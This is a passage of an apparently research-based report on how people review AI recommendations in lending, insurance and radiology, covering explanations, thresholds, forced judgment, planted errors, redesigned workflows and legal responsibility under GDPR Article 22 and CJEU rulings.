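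According to Lu, the overrides reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing bad approvals. That would be an unusually good result, because applicants would gain and the lender would lose little. But he gives no figures and does not explain how the researchers knew that refused applicants would have repaid, which a lender normally can't observe.

### Explanations with more information

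Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that explanations helped only when the reviewer also had plenty of other information. In their study, loan officers at a microloan company in China saw either 12 common facts about an applicant, such as income and home ownership, or those 12 plus about 60 more. The extra facts included online shopping, phone use, tobacco purchases and visits to places such as shopping centres and hospitals.

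W. P. Carey News' *Better together*, another account from Lu's university, gives the default rates. With the larger set of facts, 10.6 per cent of loans defaulted when officers decided alone, 5.2 per cent when the AI decided alone, and 3.1 per cent when officers decided with the AI and its explanations. With only the 12 facts, officers using the AI with explanations had a default rate about 2.5 percentage points lower than officers working alone, but did no better than the AI alone. Officers who had the larger set of facts and the AI without explanations also did no better than the AI alone.

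Lu and Zhang suggest that an unexpected factor in the explanation makes officers think again and connect it with facts they had overlooked. This requires those facts to be available to the officers. The officers contributed most in irregular cases, where an applicant's features formed no clear pattern. Their rethinking also reduced a gender bias that arose because the AI relied heavily on online gaming, which men do more often than women. Explanations don't reliably have this effect. In the European Commission's experiment, professionals who could see that the AI graded applicants on gender followed it as often as others followed the fair AI.

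A default rate covers only approved loans, so it can also fall because reviewers refuse more people. Suppose the AI approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 31 default, a rate of 5.2 per cent. If reviewers cut approvals to 500 and about 16 default, the rate falls to 3.1 per cent, but the company has turned away about 85 people who would have repaid in order to avoid about 15 defaults. Lu and Zhang report that predictions also became more accurate, so the extra refusals are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

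The two studies share two researchers and vary the same two conditions, so they are not fully independent evidence. Lenders elsewhere may also be unable or unwilling to collect data on tobacco purchases and hospital visits.

### Checking the rule instead of the decision

An explanation can also make a bad decision look reasonable. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested this for the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator. They asked 8,860 members of the public to imagine themselves as the applicant in five credit card applications and to accept or challenge each decision. Participants earned money for correct answers.

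Two of the decisions were right, and the other three were wrongful refusals. In the first refusal, the algorithm used a debt collection record that the applicant didn't have. The second was based on debt collection alone and left out an income of £180,000. The third left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

All participants saw the applicant's details and one of four explanations, chosen at random. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, whether or not it had used them, with the average for past applicants. The second showed only the factors the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt. The third added averages and data sources, and the fourth also stated the exact decision rule.

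| Explanation | Challenged wrong data | Challenged reliance on one fact | Challenged omission of relevant facts | Felt confident about challenging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of all available data | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Factors used | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Factors used, with averages and sources | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, with the decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

The plain list reduced detection of wrong data by about two points compared with two of the other explanations, but it made people much more likely to challenge flawed logic, by 6 to 20 points. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see the algorithm's logic check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether it makes sense. Adding the decision rule to an otherwise identical explanation reduced detection of all three errors, which supports this interpretation.

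Part of the list's advantage may simply come from showing the applicant's income next to the average for past applicants, which the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives as £43,166. The other explanations left income out when the algorithm had not used it. Participants could still find the £280,000 income in the applicant's details, but nothing drew their attention to it.

These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, whose evaluators caught mistakes that showed up as a conflict between the tool's reasons. A refusal based on one debt record contains no such conflict, since the rule is clear and the algorithm followed it. To catch this kind of mistake, a reviewer needs to see the information the tool did not use. Even the full list would not have helped the German couple if nobody had entered the severance pay.

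The high detection rate for wrong data probably won't carry over to loan officers. Consumers know whether a debt collector has ever pursued them, and the researchers told participants to treat the applicant's details as correct. A loan officer may have only the same faulty record that the algorithm used. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether any of the four explanations was better than none. The one correct refusal was easy to accept, because the applicant had four debt collection accounts and had used 96 per cent of her credit limit. People who saw the full list might have wrongly challenged a correct refusal that was less obvious.

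Participants who saw the algorithm's logic felt more confident and were more likely to say they had enough information, but their judgments of the decisions were less accurate. A bank that chooses between explanation screens by asking its staff which they prefer could easily pick the worse one.

### A plain yes or no

Reviewers may also use a tool better if they see less of its output. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested this in *Calibrated Coarsening* with 149 American loan specialists who averaged 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 simplified applications for real past loans and earned ten cents for every correct approval or refusal. They judged some applications without AI, and for others they saw either the AI's estimate of the chance of on-time repayment, from 0 to 100, or only whether that estimate was above a threshold of 30, 50 or 70.

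Specialists were right 74 per cent of the time when they saw only whether the estimate was above 50, compared with 70 per cent when they saw the estimate itself and 68 per cent without AI. The four-point gain over the full estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly one to seven points. They also decided about 7 per cent faster, in 43 seconds on average. The thresholds of 30 and 70 produced no improvement over working without AI.

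Hiding information can help because people give too much weight to their own impression. Suppose a specialist dislikes an application and the AI estimates a 55 per cent chance of repayment. She may refuse the loan because 55 per cent seems like weak evidence against her view. If she sees only that the estimate is above 50 per cent, it could be 55 or 95, so she has stronger evidence for repayment and is more likely to approve. But when the estimate is 95 per cent, hiding it makes her less likely to approve. In this experiment, the gains from hiding the figure outweighed the losses.

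The threshold of 50 suits a lender that loses as much by rejecting a good customer as by approving a bad loan. If a bad loan costs four times as much, the threshold should be 80, because approval is profitable on average only when the chance of repayment exceeds 80 per cent.

This remedy addresses too little reliance on the AI. Following the AI on every application would have been right 82 per cent of the time, so specialists with the simple message still lost eight percentage points by departing from it. Dreyfuss and Hoong deliberately studied cases where the person has no useful information that the AI lacks. A real loan officer may have soft information, which should count most when the AI is close to undecided, but a bare "no" doesn't show whether the estimate was 49 or 5. The underwriting systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac already give American mortgage lenders something similar,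 sorting applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer".

AI assistance also helped men nearly four times as much as women, although both did equally well without it, and it helped less experienced specialists more than experienced ones. Using a statistical model rather than a trial, Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a threshold for each specialist from her past decisions would add another 2.5 points of accuracy.

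### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Forced judgment means a reviewer has to record her own decision before the screen shows the tool's. This should reduce anchoring and make it harder to skip reading the file. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported an early test of such measures, which they called "cognitive forcing functions", in *To trust or to think* (2021), cited in *The Power of Disagreement*. They concluded that the measures can reduce over-reliance on AI.

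The evidence from lending is less encouraging. Dreyfuss and Hoong varied whether specialists saw the application or the AI's output first. For nine out of ten applications, chosen at random, they asked the specialists to estimate the chance of repayment after seeing only the first of these, and again after seeing both. For the rest, they asked only at the end. Neither the early estimate nor the order systematically affected the specialists' decisions or final estimates.

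This was a secondary check and could have missed a modest benefit. The specialists made about 6,000 decisions with AI, but only about 600 of those without an earlier estimate, so the comparison could have missed a difference in accuracy of up to about four points, as large as the gain from the yes-or-no message. The researchers had halved the planned sample from 300 to 150 shortly before they started (AEA RCT Registry, 2024). The specialists may also have got into the habit of forming an estimate even when nobody asked for one, which would have made the two sets of applications more alike.

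Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's advice doesn't guarantee that people will use the advice well. The bankers at the German savings bank rated each loan before they saw the AI's rating, yet their final ratings were no more accurate than the AI's. People who have just recorded a refusal may also look for reasons to stand by it, so a measure meant to reduce automation bias could increase algorithm aversion.

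Forced judgment also takes time, because the reviewer has to study every file, including the many where the tool is right. Suppose judging first adds one minute to each of 10,000 files, and the tool is wrong in 100 of them. If reviewers then catch 20 more errors, each one takes more than eight hours of extra work to catch. That could be worthwhile for a wrongly refused mortgage or nursing-home stay, but not for a small increase in a credit card limit. For a tool that mainly saves time by closing harmless alerts, forced judgment would remove much of the saving.

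A bank could limit the extra work by requiring a first judgment only on large, unusual or randomly chosen cases. Dreyfuss and Hoong paid specialists for accurate estimates, whereas a loan officer with a long queue could enter anything to reach the next screen. First judgments that take a few seconds, or are nearly always the same, would suggest that officers are doing this.

### Planted errors, rotation and warnings

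Planted errors measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, and they may also keep people checking a tool that is rarely wrong. The argument for this second effect follows from Dell'Acqua's model, in which people check only when the expected benefit exceeds the effort.

A firm can also use the model to estimate how many errors it would need to plant. If the effort of checking a file is a tenth of what a right decision is worth to the reviewer, she will check only when the chance of a wrong recommendation is above 10 per cent. If the tool is wrong 1 per cent of the time and nothing marks out the doubtful cases, the firm has to plant errors in about 9 per cent of files, or nine planted errors for every natural one. It could plant fewer if it paid a bonus for each one caught, as Yin and colleagues propose.

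It is unknown whether planting errors would improve real decisions. Dell'Acqua's recruiters took more time when their tool was less accurate, but their decisions were not reliably better. Reviewers who expect planted errors may also reject correct advice more often. If the tool is very accurate, even a few more wrong overrides could do more harm than catching its errors prevents.

Planted errors can also harm customers. A reviewer who accepts a planted refusal turns down a real applicant, unless the system restores the correct recommendation before the decision takes effect. Copies of closed files avoid this danger, but reviewers may recognise them.

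Rotation usually means moving staff between tasks, or having them work without the tool for a time. It should interrupt growing complacency and preserve the skill of judging a case unaided. No trial seems to have measured its effect on loan officers, claims doctors or compliance analysts. It could harm compliance work if an analyst who knows a customer's history hands the file to someone who doesn't. A firm that wants to try rotation could move staff on staggered dates, as in Wang and Baiocchi's design, and compare their errors on cases with known answers.

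Warnings are easy to add, but general ones appear to do little. Skitka's students knew that the flight aid could be wrong and still followed most of its false instructions. Belton and colleagues warned all their participants that the algorithm could make errors, yet about half or more of each group accepted the refusal of the applicant earning £280,000. Neither study had a group without a warning, so the results might have been worse without one. The warning about the discriminatory AI in the Commission's experiment had no visible effect either, but only the people using that AI received it, so the experiment can't isolate its effect.

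Telling people how accurate a tool is may not be enough. Dreyfuss and Hoong gave specialists the AI's performance figures and kept the figures available on screen, but the specialists still relied too much on their own judgment. A warning about a particular file might work better, because it directs the reviewer to a possible problem. Lu recommends that lenders highlight signals that help people notice a mismatch between the model and the case. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons helped them find such mismatches, but that doesn't establish that an automatic flag would. Reviewers might also treat files without a flag as safe, which would produce new omission errors.

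### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies by how well researchers have tested them in regulated work. A high place doesn't mean a large benefit.

| Remedy | Best evidence from regulated work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reasons together with fuller information | Field experiments with lenders | Fewer defaults and more accurate overrides |
| 2. A yes-or-no message at a suitable threshold | Randomised experiment with 149 loan specialists on past loans | Four points more accurate than with the full estimate |
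| 3. Judging first | Small comparison within the same experiment | No systematic difference |
| 4. General warnings | Experiment with bankers and recruiters, which did not test the warning separately | No visible protection |
| 5. Planted errors | None; a model and an experiment with recruiters suggest more effort | Effect on accuracy unknown |
| 6. Rotation | None | Unknown |

The field experiments and the experiment with loan specialists rank first and second, in one order or the other, and the gap is small. The field experiments involved real lending, but their results may depend on one company's unusual data. The experiment with loan specialists gives a more precise comparison, in a setting where the reviewer's own knowledge could not help.

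All the measured benefits come from lending, so an insurer or compliance department that adopts one of these remedies can't be sure it will help. It should first find out whether its reviewers follow the tool too often or too rarely. A yes-or-no message makes people follow the tool more, which would make things worse if analysts already close alerts too readily on its advice. Planted errors would probably make reviewers more suspicious of the tool, which would harm a lender whose officers already override a good model too often.

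## Adding AI to an existing process or redesigning the process

Explanations, warnings and planted errors don't change the basic process, in which a tool makes a recommendation and the person who used to decide the case still decides it. A firm can instead redesign the process by changing who decides which cases, what information staff collect, and how the firm finds its mistakes.

### Point solutions and system solutions

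The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb first wrote about AI mainly as a tool that fits into existing work. In the preface to their second book, *Power and Prediction*, they concede that this was only "the point solutions part" of the story (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2022). A point solution improves one procedure, and a firm can adopt it without changing anything around it. A system solution works only if the firm also changes the procedures that depend on it, according to the book summary in *To Gain From AI, We Need Systems Change*.

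Adding a risk score to a loan officer's screen is a point solution. A lender that uses the score to decide ordinary applications and sends its officers to visit doubtful borrowers is adopting a system solution, because it also has to change the officers' jobs, targets and the records they keep.

In theory, even adding AI to a single decision can cause problems elsewhere in the firm. In *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021) use a formal model to show that relying on AI makes decisions vary more. For example, a lender that gives every approved customer the same credit limit can easily forecast how much money it will need. If it uses AI predictions to set each limit, its funding department can't forecast this as easily. Departments that work independently avoid most of this problem but also gain less from each other. Where their decisions are closely linked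 and the firm can coordinate them, AI may be worth adopting only as part of a designed system. This explains why a good tool can disappoint, but it doesn't show which design a lender should choose.

### Four ways to divide the work

Lenders, insurers and compliance departments can divide decisions between people and a model in at least four ways.

1. Advice on every case. A reviewer sees the model's recommendation on each file and makes the decision. This adds AI to the old process, while the other three arrangements redesign it.
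2. Cases split by model confidence. The model decides the cases it finds clear, and people decide the rest. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, describes something similar in American car lending, where software approves or rejects some applications immediately and forwards others to a credit analyst. The analyst can't see everything behind the software's assessment and evaluates the application independently.
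3. Machine decision with human appeal. The model decides every case, and a person looks at one only if the applicant objects.
4. People gather soft information and the model scores it. Staff interview applicants or visit their businesses and record what they learn in a form the model can use. The model then decides.

A firm may redesign a process around AI first and later use AI to advise its staff. The Chinese lender replaced its officers with an AI, then hired new ones to make decisions with the AI's advice.

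### A thousand applications

An invented example shows how much the way work is arranged can matter when the people and the model stay the same. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, 800 clear and 200 hard. The model is right on 95 per cent of the clear cases and 70 per cent of the hard ones, while people working without it are right on 80 per cent of the hard ones.

The model alone gets 760 clear cases and 140 hard ones right, a total of 900. If people decide the hard cases instead, they get 160 right, and the total rises to 920.

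Now suppose reviewers decide every case with the model's advice. They follow 98 per cent of its correct advice on clear cases and 95 per cent on hard ones, and they correct 20 per cent of its errors. They get about 753 clear cases and 145 hard ones right, or 898 in all. That is seven fewer correct decisions than the model alone on the clear cases and five more on the hard ones. The reviewers also do worse on the hard cases than they would without the advice, because they accept four fifths of the model's errors. To match the split's total, they would have to correct about 42 per cent of those errors.

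Suppose applicants can appeal. The model refuses 400 of them, 50 wrongly, and makes 50 bad approvals, which nobody appeals. Twenty of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, along with 35 whom the model was right to refuse. If the person who hears the appeals is right 80 per cent of the time, she corrects 16 refusals and wrongly reverses seven, which raises the number of correct decisions from 900 to 909.

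| Arrangement | Files a person handles | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 900 |
| Advice on every case | 1,000 | 898 |
| Split by model confidence | 200 | 920 |
| Machine decision with appeal | 55 | 909 |
| People gather information on hard cases, model scores it | 200 | More than 920 if the model's accuracy on hard cases rises above 80% |

Having the model advise on every case takes the most work and gives the worst result here, although the reviewers make few obvious mistakes. The split depends on two assumptions that may be false. The first is that the model can identify the hard cases. If it sent people 200 files at random, they would have to get more than about 90 per cent right to improve the total, because the model would have got about that many right itself. The second is that people are better than the model at the hard cases. If they were right on only 65 per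 cent of them, the split would produce 890 correct decisions, fewer than the model alone.

### Car loans decided by people or by software

A large experiment in American car lending casts doubt on the second assumption. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied one of the ten largest car lenders, which launched an automated underwriting system in 2013. The lender randomly assigned each application to the system or a human underwriter with equal probability. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships produced 140,000 loans.

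Profit on loans underwritten by the machine was 2.7 percentage points higher than the 26.4 per cent on human underwriters' loans, an increase of 10.2 per cent. The machine's loans carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on average, but their borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a reduction of 6.8 per cent.

According to the published abstract of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the machine did about equally well on low-risk, simple loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the human underwriters' results worsened considerably while the machine's stayed fairly stable. Sending the hard cases to people would therefore have given this lender's underwriters the loans they handled worst.

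Part of the machine's advantage came from the underwriters' incentives. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate when a high-risk borrower wanted a loan of more than 125 per cent of the car's value. Because several lenders could bid for the same loan, an underwriter who wanted to win it had reason to offer a risky borrower a loan just below that limit at a good rate. Among these loans, the machine's profit advantage grew to 7.5 percentage points, and its default rate after three years was eight points lower. Changing how the lender rewarded its underwriters might have achieved some of this improvement without automating their decisions.

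Random assignment makes this some of the best evidence on human and automated lending, but the profit figures are averages per loan. The underwriters' lower interest rates may have won more business, so the difference in the lender's total profit could be smaller. Many loans were also still outstanding, so Jansen and colleagues had to predict how many would default. Those predictions probably don't explain the result, because the machine's profit advantage was about the same on completed loans. No underwriters in the experiment saw the machine's recommendation, so it can't show how giving them that advice or splitting decisions between them and the machine would have performed.

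### Complexity and missing information

Complex files and opaque files are hard for different reasons, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the slider experiment in trade credit, where Costello and colleagues found that lenders' discretion helped with the most opaque borrowers. A complex file may contain everything relevant, such as six debts, two part-time jobs and an old bankruptcy, but be hard to weigh as a whole. With an opaque file, the difficulty is finding the missing fact that would settle the case.

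People seem to be much better at finding facts than at weighing them. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) studied a large Chinese lender to small businesses that randomly assigned borrowers to its loan officers. The officers saw recorded personal and accounting data and could phone the borrower to learn more. Liu trained one model to predict repayment from the recorded data, and others to imitate how each officer used that data.

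The repayment model drew on 147 useful variables, while individual officers used only 25 to 56. Officers also overreacted to striking accounting figures and lent too little to borrowers who had them. Liu calculated that using the model's predictions to allocate larger loans would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38 per cent. Yet the officers had learned something useful by telephone, because the part of their decisions that the recorded data could not explain strongly predicted how the loans turned out. They also gathered more soft information after seeing the striking figures to which they overreacted.

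Liu then retrained the model on loans handled by the officers who were best at gathering soft information. On past loans, the retrained model produced better decisions than either the officers or the original model. This is the closest evidence here for having people gather information and a model score it, but the model was never given notes of the telephone calls, so it captured only soft information that was correlated with the recorded data. A lender might do better if its officers recorded what they learned, although officers with sales targets could also work out which answers raise a score.

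Jansen and colleagues defined a loan's complexity as the expected size of the error in predicting whether it would default. This measure can't fully separate complexity from missing information, because a thin credit file also makes default hard to predict. Car loan underwriters may have had little chance to get the missing information, because they deal with borrowers through a dealer, who wants to sell the car. The sellers in the trade-credit experiment, by contrast, dealt with their own customers. A lender deciding where to send a hard case should therefore consider both how uncertain the model is and whether someone could find the missing information.

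### Radiologists who did better without the advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) suggests that showing a person the model's prediction can do harm even when she has extra information and is free to ignore the prediction. The researchers hired 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. They first circulated the study in 2023 and issued the latest version in August 2026.

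The radiologists worked with four combinations of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and all three. The AI had not seen the clinical history. Agarwal and colleagues compared every diagnosis with the combined judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the participating radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent.

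To explain this, the researchers estimated how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own view:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds before seeing it).

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would count only what the AI added to her own reading, and her *b* and *d* would both equal 1. In the version that best fitted the data, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds of disease by ten multiplied them by less than two. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of giving the AI too much weight.

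Automation neglect alone would have left the radiologists better off with the AI than without it. The harm came because they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist has noticed a faint shadow and judged it probably harmless. If the AI then gives a 40 per cent chance of disease because of the same shadow, she may count the shadow again and raise her estimate. When the AI's figure was between 20 and 60 per cent, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, though correct reasoning would have lowered them.

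A loan officer could easily count the same evidence twice. If she is already worried about an applicant's debts, a low score may worry her more, even though the score is low because of those debts. If the lender wants her to contribute independent information, it has a reason not to show her the score.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign cases to radiologists, the AI or both, assuming a radiologist's time cost $10 per patient. If missing a disease cost less than $100, the AI would decide almost every case. If it cost much more, radiologists would take part in 51 per cent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Few cases would go to a radiologist assisted by the AI, partly because assistance made radiologists about 4 per cent slower.

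No hospital tried this division of cases, and the calculation treats each disease separately. Radiologists might also read X-rays differently if they knew that the AI had passed them only certain patients. Individual results differed from the average, as 48 per cent of the radiologists improved with the AI, and training might help others combine its assessments with their own. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to generative AI.

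Pranav Rajpurkar, a member of the team, has since argued for separate roles in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, written with the physician Eric Topol. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," he said in a press release from RSNA (2025), the radiologists' society that publishes the journal. Because Rajpurkar helped run the experiment, the editorial isn't independent support for its conclusion.

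### A hundred experiments on people and AI

Results from many other tasks support the case against having AI advise on every decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

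Much depended on which was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One group of researchers used the same experimental design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
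| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, loan officers who are generally less accurate than their lender's model will probably be poor at spotting its mistakes. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, so a better interface may not solve the problem.

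*AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), a larger analysis by the same team, reached similar conclusions. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results. Only 171 results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in these the combination did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The 2024 analysis covered mostly traditional AI, so the shortfall does not seem to be limited to older tools. The difference between the 2024 figure of 0.23 and the new 0.35 is too uncertain to show that the shortfall has grown.

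This comparison may slightly exaggerate the loss, because researchers who measure two scores imperfectly and keep the higher one will sometimes keep a score that was higher only by chance. A firm also has to choose before it knows the result, and may not be allowed to choose the AI alone. The results varied greatly between experiments, so neither average is a forecast for a particular bank.

There is much less evidence that redesign works. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Those combinations did better than either alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the uncertainty ranges from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87. Researchers have shown fairly well that giving people AI advice on every case often fails to make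 full use of a good model, but they have rarely tested the alternatives.

### Why lenders automate unequally

Car lenders have not all automated their decisions fully, even if software is more profitable. Khoei studied records of American car loans that lenders had packaged and sold to investors, and found large differences in how much lenders automated their decisions. Capital One and Ford Credit automated almost all of them, Nissan's finance company made more than half manually, and Fifth Third Bank used only people. These shares hardly changed between 2018 and 2022.

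Some lenders may keep underwriters because they work closely with dealers or sell loans together with insurance and other products. Khoei mainly explains it by people's ability to adapt better when conditions change suddenly, which she tested using the COVID-19 pandemic. At Nissan and Volkswagen's finance companies, the chance of an automated decision jumped at certain credit scores. Borrowers just above and below these scores were otherwise similar, so she could compare automated and human decisions.

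Before the pandemic, automated and manual loans near these scores defaulted at about the same rate. Afterwards, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely within three years. Underwriters had made smaller loans for shorter periods, while the software apparently continued much as before. Khoei suggests that the underwriters noticed layoffs in particular industries and gave less weight to credit scores that government relief had temporarily raised. She did not observe their reasoning, but the change in loan terms fits this explanation.

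The direction of this result is more credible than its size. The average three-year default rate in the sample was only 2.7 per cent, so a gap of 14.3 percentage points is surprisingly large. The gap applies only to the roughly one in 12 borrowers for whom a slightly higher credit score changed the method of decision. In a broader comparison, three-year default rates at fully automated lenders rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to lenders that used both methods, though the two groups of lenders may have differed in other ways.

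The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. The software in Jansen and colleagues' experiment had its greatest advantage with risky borrowers, but it operated in stable conditions, where past loans were a good guide to new ones. During the pandemic, the most important facts appeared in the news before they reached the data, so a model trained on earlier borrowers could not reliably assess an ordinary file, even if every field was complete.

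After the pandemic began, lenders that used both software and human underwriters moved only about 2.6 per cent of their loans from software to underwriters, because their underwriters were already busy and training new ones took time. Fully automated lenders could not do this because they had no underwriters. The gap in defaults later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models.

A lender might therefore reasonably pay for some manual underwriting as protection in unusual years, even if it earns less in normal ones. But the results don't show that lenders kept their underwriters for this reason.

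### What redesign costs

The first cost of redesign is making the change. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) lists several things a firm needs, including compatible data, new workflows and clear accountability. Experience with earlier technologies suggests that firms can pay for these things long before they benefit. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, cite research showing that firms' measured productivity fell in the first years after they invested in information technology and rose only later. Some organizations never benefited much. Hospitals that introduced electronic records without access to enough skilled local workers still had substantially higher costs six years later.

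Staff may also lose skills. In the example of 1,000 applications, splitting the work would leave officers with only the hard cases, and they could lose their sense of what an ordinary borrower looks like. If the model decides everything unless someone appeals, a new officer may never learn to assess a complete file. The pandemic showed that a lender can be slow to rebuild this capacity when it needs it.

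When one model makes most of the decisions, the same errors recur across more applications. If one of 20 underwriters wrongly distrusts seasonal businesses, about a twentieth of seasonal applicants are affected, and a colleague may notice. If the model has the same flaw, it affects every seasonal applicant, and applying again to the same lender won't help. If several lenders bought the same model, the flaw could affect their applicants too.

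Appeals also become harder. When an underwriter refuses a loan, the person who hears the appeal can ask her what she saw. After an automated refusal, that person may have only a score and a list of factors, and the applicant has to supply any fact the model lacked. Insurers and lenders can't assume that people will do this, given how few Medicare Advantage patients appeal when they are refused a nursing-home stay.

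A lender could reduce these problems by sending a random 5 per cent of clear cases to officers without showing them the model's answer. In the example, officers would review 40 extra files per 1,000 applications. This would keep them in practice, and the lender could treat a rise in disagreements between officers and the model as a sign that the model no longer fitted the applicants. The sample would contain only about two of the model's 40 errors on clear cases, so the lender would have to combine many months of results to estimate an error rate.

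The law rules out some of these arrangements. A California health insurer, for example, can't let a model refuse care on medical grounds and wait for the patient to appeal.

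## Who answers for the decision

Asking who is responsible for a decision made with AI can mean asking who made it, who has to explain it, who pays if it was wrong, or who faces discipline. When a tool recommends a decision and a person signs it, each question can have a different answer. The signature may establish who formally made the decision but leave the other questions open.

### One refused loan

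Suppose the German bank refuses the couple with the severance pay. Their rating included no income, the traffic light turned red, and the front-desk adviser accepted the recommendation and signed.

Formally, the adviser made the decision, but managers had approved a rule that ignores severance pay, and IT staff had built it into the software. According to one of the two accounts of how such banks work, the adviser also had no authority to override a clear red light.

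The bank has to explain the decision to the couple. Because it chose the rules and holds the file, it can't refer them to the adviser or the software vendor for the reasons. If a credit bureau's score determined the decision, the bureau may also owe them an explanation.

When a bank mistakenly refuses a couple a loan, they bear the first loss, because they must go without the money or borrow elsewhere on worse terms. Nobody has a general right to a loan, so the mistake is not unlawful in itself. The couple can claim compensation only if the bank also broke a rule, for instance by discriminating or mishandling their data. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows an applicant who sues individually, rather than in a class action, to recover actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. The vendor of the AI tool usually pays only if its contract with the bank requires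 it.

If an adviser follows the AI tool's red light and refuses a loan to a couple who would have repaid it, probably nobody faces discipline, because the bank never learns of the mistake. If the couple complain, the file shows the adviser's name and not the manager's. But if she overrides the red light and the couple default, the bank sees the loss and asks her to justify the loan. An adviser who worries about her job therefore has a reason to accept the refusal even if she doubts it.

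### When a signature counts in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

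Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives a bank a reason to have an employee sign off on its decisions. If a person really decided, Article 22 doesn't apply and the bank needs none of the exceptions. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a firm can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

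In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) examined an earlier step in the process. A lender had turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau Schufa. She asked Schufa for her data. It gave her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. Schufa also said that its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions.

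Software alone had produced the score, so the difficult issue, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, was whether a score could be a "decision". The court held that it can, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, OQ couldn't have demanded an explanation of the automated decision from Schufa, because Schufa would officially have decided nothing. The lender couldn't have given her one either, because lenders generally don't know how Schufa calculates a score.

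A score of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The CJEU left the referring court in Wiesbaden to assess whether German law on scoring provides a valid exception. A bank employee's signature on the refusal doesn't make the bureau's score lawful, because the automated decision came earlier.

The ruling does not set a percentage at which reliance counts as strong. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Like any agreement rate, this refusal rate is an imperfect measure of deference, because careful officers would also refuse most applicants with low scores if the scores were accurate.

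The ruling may not help the couple with the severance pay. Schufa's score was only one part of the bank's rating, and the missing income appears to have mattered more. But Article 22 could still apply to the bank's own rating if the adviser merely confirmed it.

### What an explanation has to contain

In 2025, the CJEU considered what companies must explain about automated credit assessments, in a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator had refused a customer because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the court that had to enforce the ruling asked the CJEU what would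 count as such information.

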